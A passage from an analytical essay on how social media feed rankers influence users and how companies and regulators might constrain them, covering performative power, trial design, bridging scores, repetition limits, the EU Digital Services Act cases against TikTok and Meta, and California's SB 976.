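These trials estimate what one change to a feed does on average. Performative power, a measure that Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner introduced in 2022, concerns the most that a platform could do with any of the changes open to it:

P = max over f in F of the average over users u of E[d(z(u), z_f(u))]

F is the set of actions the platform could take. z(u) is a user's outcome under the current ranking, z_f(u) is the outcome under action f, and d is the distance between them. E denotes the expected distance, which we use because outcomes are partly random. The outcome could be a click, an hour of viewing or an opinion, and a platform may have great power over one and very little over another.

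A trial's average effect gives a lower bound on this power because the trial tests only one action and averaging lets changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a ranker moves one user's opinion by 0.1 and another's by −0.1, the average effect is zero but the average distance moved is 0.1. Taken at face value, Gauthier and colleagues' result for Zelensky means that X could change the answers of at least 7.4 percent of users like those who switched to the ranked feed.

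Nyhan and colleagues measured both how extreme people's views were and which side they favored in 2020, and found no change in either. Opposite shifts canceling out in the average therefore don't easily explain the 2020 results. Such cancellation is still a real concern for feeds, because users who start out neutral in Rossi and colleagues' model can drift to either side.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues have since estimated performative power for online search. Their browser extension randomly rearranges search results without the user noticing and records how clicks change. Each rearrangement imitates a change the search company could make to its own ranking, so the difference in clicks estimates how far the company can steer web traffic.

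The same method would work for a feed. If 9 percent of users like the street post when it is ranked first and 3 percent like it when it is ranked twentieth, as in the position bias example, the platform's power over that reaction is at least six percentage points. But such an experiment measures power over immediate behavior, which is much easier to change than political attitudes. In 2020, switching people to a chronological feed cut their time on the platforms by a fifth but had no detectable effect on their opinions.

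### The case that rankers matter little

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed research on online misinformation and argue that public debate has greatly exaggerated its harm. They find that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe strongly motivated to look for it. They consider it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for this exposure, or that social media is a primary cause of polarization.

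The trials support much of this view. Nyhan and colleagues point out that political posts are a small part of Facebook, that people also get information from television and friends, and that persuasion is difficult, particularly during a heated election. They suggest that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views. The trials that found effects found no large ones. Switching on X's ranker had no measurable effect on party loyalties, and six months of ranking designed to be constructive had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence.

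This reading is stronger for attitudes that people have held for years than for opinions about new events, such as a war or a criminal investigation, where Gauthier and colleagues found most of their effects. Most of the 2020 measures concerned parties, candidates, ideology and the election, and many Americans had probably already made up their minds about these.

A defender of this view could also fairly object that if every null result is put down to something important the trial left out, no trial could count against the theory. Anyone who appeals to the closed loop to explain a null result should therefore say what the trial left out, in which direction it would change the result, and how to test that.

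### What a trial on a few users leaves out

All of these trials changed the feeds of a tiny share of users. Those users' friends, the people who write posts, and the models trained on everyone's reactions stayed almost exactly as they were. The trials therefore measured how one control action affects one person at a time. A platform that changed its ranker for everyone would also change the friends, the writers, and the models.

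Ignoring how friends influence each other probably makes the estimates too small. In the earlier example of friends A and B, showing articles in favor of car-free streets only to A moved A's opinion to 0.48 and B's to 0.19. If the ranker showed them to both, each opinion would settle at 0.67. A trial that treated only A and used B as the control would measure an effect of 0.29, less than half the effect of changing both feeds. With a more distant control user, it would still measure only 0.48, because B's influence keeps A's opinion lower.

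Stray and colleagues expect their rankers would have larger effects if platforms adopted them than the trial measured. They cite experiments in which less polarized users later liked and shared posts that were less polarizing, which would extend the benefit to people who see those posts. They also expect creators to write more constructively if ranking rewards it. Finally, their extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so participants still saw many posts that the new rankers had not affected.

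The argument about creators is less convincing than the others. Milli and colleagues note that the chronological trial couldn't measure changes in what people post, and Clementson makes a similar point about the supply of misinformation. But creators can also work against a ranker's purpose, as some publishers and parties did after Facebook's 2018 change. If a platform promoted posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, some creators would probably learn to write insults in a compassionate tone. A small trial wouldn't detect this, so the new ranker would look better than it would be in general use.

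Retraining the ranker could also weaken the effect of an experimental change to the feed. In Nyhan and colleagues' trial, people who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to react to the ones they did see. A ranker trained on those reactions might predict more engagement with like-minded posts and restore some of the exposure the researchers had removed, unless the platform kept increasing the demotion.

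A trial's timing and length can bias its results in either direction. Participants in the 2020 trials had already used ranked feeds for years, and a few months without one might not undo the effects, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest for X. The trials would then understate how much ranking had changed people. But an effect measured after a week may fade as people get used to the new feed, so a short trial can overstate the long-term effect of a change. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for participants to adjust, but creators and participants' friends had no reason to adjust, because almost nobody else's feed had changed.

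Because of the effects they omit, the trials more likely underestimate than overestimate what ranking has already done to public debate. For a proposed new ranker, the direction of the error is much harder to predict. In both cases, the size of the omitted effects is unknown and could be trivial.

### A trial that could settle the question

A platform could test for these effects by randomizing towns as well as individuals. The new ranker would go to no one in some towns, a tenth of users in others, and everyone in the rest. If rankers influence people mainly through their own feeds, users with the new ranker should end up with similar attitudes wherever they live. If the loop through friends and local creators matters, the effect should grow with the share of local users who have the new ranker. The attitudes of users who kept the old ranker should also change in towns where most of their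 neighbors had switched.

The trial would need several other features:

- It should last for at least a year and survey the same people repeatedly, so that researchers can see whether effects grow or fade.
- The platform should train separate models on data from the towns with the old and new rankers. A shared model would carry some effects of the new ranker into the control towns.
- Some participants should be new to the platform, because they have no history of ranked recommendations.
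- Researchers should also measure what people post, including how hostile or accurate it is.
- The platform should keep the control ranker fixed or record every change to it. Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact effects and timing of most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes are still not public.

Such a trial would be large but feasible for a major platform. It could compare 100 towns where everyone has the new ranker with 100 where no one does, and survey 200 users in each town. If 1 percent of the variation in people's attitudes were between towns, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. It would need 40,000 survey responses, while a trial that randomized individuals would need about 12,600 for the same chance of detecting that effect.

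The hardest part would be keeping the towns separate. That might be possible for Facebook groups about local schools and streets, but people on X follow accounts from all over the country. Senators and national newspapers wouldn't change how they write because 100 towns had a new ranker. Changing the ranker for a whole country with its own language would also show how politicians and national newspapers respond, but there are too few such countries for a randomized experiment, and the effects of an election or a war in one of them could easily be mistaken for effects of the ranker.

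## Constraints on the ranker and supervision above it

Companies and governments have to decide how to limit rankers without waiting for such a trial. Several controllers already act on the ranker from above or alongside it, but most react far more slowly than it does.

| Controller | What it can do | Main feedback | Typical reaction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | React, mute, change settings, leave | What they see and how they feel | Seconds, or months if regret builds slowly |
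| Engineers | Change weights, features and training data | A/B tests | One or two weeks per test |
| Executives | Set goals, approve or block launches | Daily users, revenue, retention | Months |
| Auditors | Test the system and report failures | Company records and their own tests | About a year |
| Regulators | Demand information and changes, impose fines | Risk reports, audits, complaints, investigations | Years |

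A slow supervisor can control a fast system if the system's rule stays the same. A thermostat switches the heating many times a day but follows one rule all winter, so the householder can change the target just a few times a year. A ranker's rule can change every month, so a regulator may finish investigating a version that the company has already replaced. It therefore makes more sense for regulators to set limits that apply to every version than to object to particular weights.

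Outsiders also get poorer feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's guide notes that independent agencies can crash-test cars, but argues that nobody outside the major platforms can collect meaningful data on how feeds affect people. Executives have much better data, but they may use it to protect the company's goals, as when Zuckerberg made the wider removal of a ranking boost depend on how it would affect MSI.

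### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking, a term the technologist Aviv Ovadya popularized in 2022, rewards posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. It is meant to keep a ranker from promoting hostile posts because one side enjoys them.

Suppose a town has 800 supporters of car-free streets and 200 opponents. The platform estimates what percentage of each group would approve of a post, then multiplies the two percentages and takes the square root.

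| Post | Supporters | Opponents | All users | Bridging score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on opponents | 40% | 2% | 32.4% | 8.9 |
| Proposal for delivery hours | 20% | 18% | 19.6% | 19.0 |
| Harbor photograph | 30% | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0 |

Overall approval ranks the attack first and the proposal last, while the bridging score ranks the attack last. Averaging the two groups' percentages would still rank the attack (21) above the proposal (19). The bridging score multiplies them instead, so enthusiasm from one group can't make up for near-total rejection by the other.

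The platform also needs to know who belongs to which group. X's Community Notes attaches a reader-written note to a post if people with different views find the note helpful. It infers those views from how people rated earlier notes. A feed could do the same with likes, but it would need reactions from both groups to each post, so it would have to do some exploration, showing posts to people it wouldn't otherwise show them to.

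People can game the score by pretending to belong to the other side, most easily when that side is small. If 40 new accounts behaved like opponents for a few weeks and then approved of the attack, overall approval would rise only from 32.4 to 35 percent. But approval among apparent opponents would rise from 2 to 18 percent, which would triple the bridging score to 27 and put the attack above the proposal.

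Bridging can fail without any cheating. The photograph outscores both political posts, so a platform that applied the score to everything might produce a pleasant feed from which nobody learns about the street closure. An accurate report that the council misspent money on the closure might appeal only to opponents and rank near the bottom. A post that insults a third group, such as tourists, might rank high because both groups enjoy it. A platform could reduce these problems by comparing political posts only with one another and checking accuracy separately.

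The evidence for bridging in feeds is still modest. In Stray and colleagues' trial, the ranker that inserted posts that both sides were predicted to value did not have a statistically significant effect on polarization on its own.

### Limits on repeated exposure

A limit on repetition addresses a different hazard, in which each video is acceptable but hundreds of similar ones are harmful. TikTok's main limit of this kind is called dispersion. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok uses it to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may become a problem when viewed repeatedly. TikTok does not state in its 2025 risk report how much repetition it tolerates.

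The simplest version would cap a theme's share of the feed, but share can be a poor measure of exposure because it depends on how much a person watches. In one week, Gabriel watched 40 videos about self-diagnosing ADHD. If he watched 60 videos a day, those 40 made up less than a tenth of his feed, so a 10% cap would have allowed them all. For someone who watches 300 videos a day, the same cap would allow 210 a week on one theme.

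A weekly limit of ten such videos would restrict Gabriel more effectively. It might also block the psychologist's video if the classifier put it in the same theme. Creators could get around the limit by using new euphemisms or presenting weight-loss videos as cooking videos. The platform therefore has to update its themes regularly and test whether helpful videos still reach users.

Testing such a limit raises an ethical problem because the control group goes without its protection. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review. The company had made changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide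 before he died by suicide in February 2022.

No one can tell from one death whether the safeguard would have helped him. But a company can measure a safeguard's effect with a control group far smaller than 10 percent of its users. On a platform with 100 million users, 10 percent is 10 million people, more than 60 times the 157,000 answers per group needed to detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. The company could also exclude minors and stop the test as soon as the benefit is clear.

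### Letting users set the rules

Users can influence a feed by choosing a different ranker or by giving instructions to the existing one. Bluesky, for example, lets users choose among feeds that other people have built. The risk is that a ranker keeps acting on reactions the user would not endorse.

Plain-language controls would let someone type "fewer videos about diagnosing yourself." A language model could label the matching videos, and the ranker could subtract a penalty from their scores. Suppose the ranker predicts that Gabriel will watch a self-diagnosis video for 50 seconds and a cooking video for 25. A penalty of 20 leaves the self-diagnosis video ahead, 30 to 25, but a penalty of 30 puts the cooking video first. If Gabriel then watches another self-diagnosis video to the end and the prediction rises to 60, the self-diagnosis video returns to the top, although his request hasn't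 changed.

This may be similar to what happens on TikTok. According to Martin, the European Commission found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. A filter that removed all matching videos would be more reliable than a penalty, but it would also remove videos the user wanted if the request was vague.

Users can't easily choose a ranker without knowing how it works. The Knight First Amendment Institute's guide proposes "Feed Cards," modeled on the window stickers on new cars, that would summarize where a feed gets its posts, what information it uses to rank them and what the ranking is designed to maximize. The cards would help users distinguish a feed that maximizes viewing time from one that shows posts from accounts they follow, but wouldn't show how either feed would affect them after a year.

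Most people also don't use controls, so controls do little for them. Gabriel wants the videos and probably wouldn't ask for fewer. A company can satisfy a demand for user control by adding a button that hardly anyone finds. Isola notes that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the tools work.

### Alarms for slow changes

These constraints may all miss a gradual change across the whole platform. In the earlier example, 100 launches in a year each raised the share of hostile posts by 0.2 percent, too little for any single test to detect. A population-level alarm could catch the accumulated change.

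Suppose raters check a random sample of 10,000 displayed posts each week, and 10 percent are hostile at the start. Sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so the platform sets the alarm three standard deviations above the starting share, at 10.9 percent. If nothing changes, chance alone will trigger the alarm about once in 14 years. With two launches a week, the true share reaches 10.9 percent after about 43 launches, or five months.

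The platform has to keep the original baseline. If it compared each week with the average of the previous four, the expected difference would be only 0.1 percentage points, and the alarm would probably never go off.

An alarm can't identify why hostility rose. The cause might be an election rather than the ranker, so the platform would need to compare users on the current ranker with a small group on an old one. Even that comparison would miss changes in what people write. Staff could also avoid an alarm by narrowing the definition of hostility, so someone outside the ranking team should control the definition and have the authority to pause launches. Creators could avoid one by replacing insults with sarcasm that raters overlook. Penalties on predicted preference shifts could complement the alarm because they apply before a launch.

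### The Digital Services Act as a control loop

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts a supervising loop around platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

1. At least once a year, the platform assesses the systemic risks of its service, including those from its recommender. Risks to civic discourse, elections, minors and mental well-being all count.
2. The platform adopts reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
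3. An independent auditor, whom the platform pays, checks each year whether it has met its obligations.
4. Approved researchers can request data to study the risks and the measures.
5. The European Commission uses this information and its own investigations to decide whether to demand changes or impose a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

The law also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This lets people leave a personalized feedback loop, but the alternative feed isn't necessarily better. In the 2020 trial, a chronological feed on Facebook showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, and a list of the most popular posts would still have the rich-get-richer effect.

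The loop depends heavily on the quality of the platform's own assessment. TikTok acknowledges in its report that personalized recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. But as Isola points out, TikTok gives these risks a single set of ratings as part of a broad category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates that category's risk as "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after.

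Part of the evidence for the lower rating is the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the removal figures can't show whether it works. They would be the same whether a user got two videos about sadness or two hundred. An auditor could verify every figure and still miss this problem.

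### What the Commission had found by late 2026

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the feed's "rabbit hole effect" appeared to violate the DSA. The Commission was concerned about repeated exposure to videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, and it faulted TikTok's risk assessment and safeguards. Martin reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform.

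It followed other preliminary findings that year:

| Date | Platform | Main concern | Change the Commission wants in recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 6 | TikTok | Addictive design | Adapt the recommender |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors | Stop recommending minors' posts to other users |
| July 10 | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Rely less on engagement |
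| November 6 | TikTok | Rabbit holes | Rely more on what users say they want |

In its February announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission said that TikTok's assessment left out feedback the platform could collect, including how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. Neither measures regret directly, but a minor who watches videos at 3 a.m. every school night gives the platform some reason to worry. The Commission also judged TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss.

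The case against Meta rests on similar concerns. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) faults Meta's assessment of autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and personalized recommendations. It suggests turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and changing the recommender. Verfassungsblog's commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the finding's legal basis "contestable."

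The November proposals are more specific. They include no longer using viewing time to make recommendations, making controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

Dropping viewing time would probably help someone like Gabriel, who watches because he is worried. But TikTok gets a viewing time for every video and likes for only some, so the ranker would also learn more slowly what people enjoy. The ranker might still recover part of the lost signal if people tend to like and share the videos they watch longest. The Commission would therefore need to check whether repetition had fallen, not only whether TikTok had stopped using viewing time.

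TikTok disputes the findings and told reporters that they "distort our platform's architecture." It can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision. According to Martin, investigators used internal documents and data, and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. This could be good evidence of what TikTok shows people, but it is harder to establish whether those videos harmed them, especially since investigators deliberately chose content that seems harmless in isolation. Officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the results.

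The supervisory loop is slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on February 19, 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so the rabbit-hole finding took more than two and a half years. At X's recent pace of about one weight change a month, a ranker would go through about 32 versions in that time. The Meta investigation began in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach a preliminary finding, according to 5Rights' *Meta preliminarily found in breach of the DSA over addictive design*.

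Researchers could provide faster feedback, but their access to data is in dispute. Bot Mutiny lists an October 2025 preliminary finding against TikTok over researchers' access to public data. The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. A fixed rule could work faster than a new investigation for each platform, although a company might comply by adding one other signal with a tiny weight.

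### California and the mirror

California's SB 976 restricts personalization itself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the law as covering feeds that use information about the viewer to select or prioritize users' posts. A company that knows a user is a minor needs a parent's verifiable consent to provide such a feed. It must also let parents limit their child's time on the feed, with a default of one hour a day. The law makes exceptions, including for posts from a creator the user has expressly asked to see.

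Meta, TikTok and Google argued that the restrictions violate the First Amendment because their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila declined to block the restrictions. He found that the companies had not shown that their feeds are expressive, because the feeds rely on models that predict what will keep people engaged. He called the models' output "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests."

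This may be a reasonable answer to the legal question, but a mirror is a poor model of a feed because a ranker may change the interests it reflects. The state's own case for the law assumes that feeds affect children. Both claims can be true, since a feed can affect children without expressing anything.

The ruling could affect which constraints governments can impose. In *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that Davila considered barring self-harm content a value judgment, but not an algorithm's choice to show cat videos to someone likely to watch them. By this reasoning, a legislature would probably find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to require bridging, because a company could object that a bridging requirement replaced its editorial judgment with the state's. Companies might also add a few editorial terms to their scoring formulas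 to strengthen their claim to protection.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that SB 976's default setting for like counts was probably unconstitutional. Davila later refused to suspend the feed restrictions during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state was still arguing its case before the Ninth Circuit in October.

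In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) makes a different objection. He argues that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive other people's speech. Hazard analysis partly supports his concern, because withholding a recommendation can also be unsafe. Without parental consent, a teenager in Gabriel's position would be spared a stream of self-diagnosis videos, but the feed also couldn't use his history to find him the psychologist's video, even if the ranker were designed to protect him.

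### Who may set the target?

A deeper objection, which applies to companies and governments alike, is that a target for public discourse is a political choice, because people disagree about how much anger, conflict or agreement a healthy society needs. Bridging in the United States of the 1850s might have held back abolitionists, whose views enraged slaveholders, in favor of writers who offended nobody with power. Even if everyone agreed on the target, it might still be wrong to treat citizens as a process to be steered. People can examine an argument and reject it, but when a feed is arranged to change their opinion, they don't know what the ranker withheld.

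Every feed influences people, and even a chronological feed favors those who post often. But this unavoidable side effect doesn't entitle a platform to deliberately steer people's behavior, such as how they vote, through the way it ranks posts.

A more promising reply is to limit what the ranker does instead of choosing what people should think. For example, a rule could limit a feed to ten weight-loss videos a week unless the user asks for more, and a platform could follow it by counting videos. If the rule were instead that users' average opinion must stay near neutral, the platform would have to monitor people's opinions and correct them. Mariano and Frasca's penalty on opinions far from neutral has this problem.

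Such limits still require someone to judge which subjects to restrict. The Commission focused on sadness, isolation and body image, but another government might decide that people were seeing too many videos about protests. A cap on every subject would avoid singling out any one of them, but it would also frustrate people with harmless interests such as chess and could keep comforting posts from a bereaved person. It would help to publish the list of restricted themes, require evidence of harm for each and let adults opt out.

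Letting users choose shows more respect for their independence. It works well when the choice mainly affects the user making it and that user has had a fair chance to think about it. But a ranker may already have shaped the preferences behind the choice. The choice can also affect friends, as when articles shown only to one person shifted a friend's opinion. And whoever picks the default still decides for most people, because most people never change a setting.

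The remaining reply is to let the people affected decide the weights together. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi et al., 2025) argues that users, creators and others with a stake should help design recommenders. Designers usually propose a system and users only evaluate it, often without knowing that they are in an A/B test. The paper's approach draws on participatory design, which began in Scandinavian labor movements to give workers a say over technology in their workplaces.

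A panel could compare pairs of posts, and engineers could work out which weights fit its answers, so the panel wouldn't need to understand the scoring formula. In the earlier example, ranking the harbor photograph above the street argument implies a reply weight below 8.25. Suppose five members' ideal weights are 2, 4, 6, 9 and 14. If each member likes a weight less the further it is from their ideal, 6 would beat any other weight in a majority vote because it is the median.

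With several weights to decide at once, there may be no such winner. A majority could prefer one formula to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The result would then depend on the order of the votes, which gives power to whoever sets that order. Ekstrand and colleagues treat the distribution of power as a central question in participatory design, and here that question would include who picks the panel and the pairs of posts it sees.

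A panel also can't foresee how a million users and creators will respond to its formula. It would need to meet again after seeing the results, but engineers might change the weights several times between meetings. The panel could instead approve a range, such as a reply weight between 4 and 8, and require the company to get its approval before going outside it.
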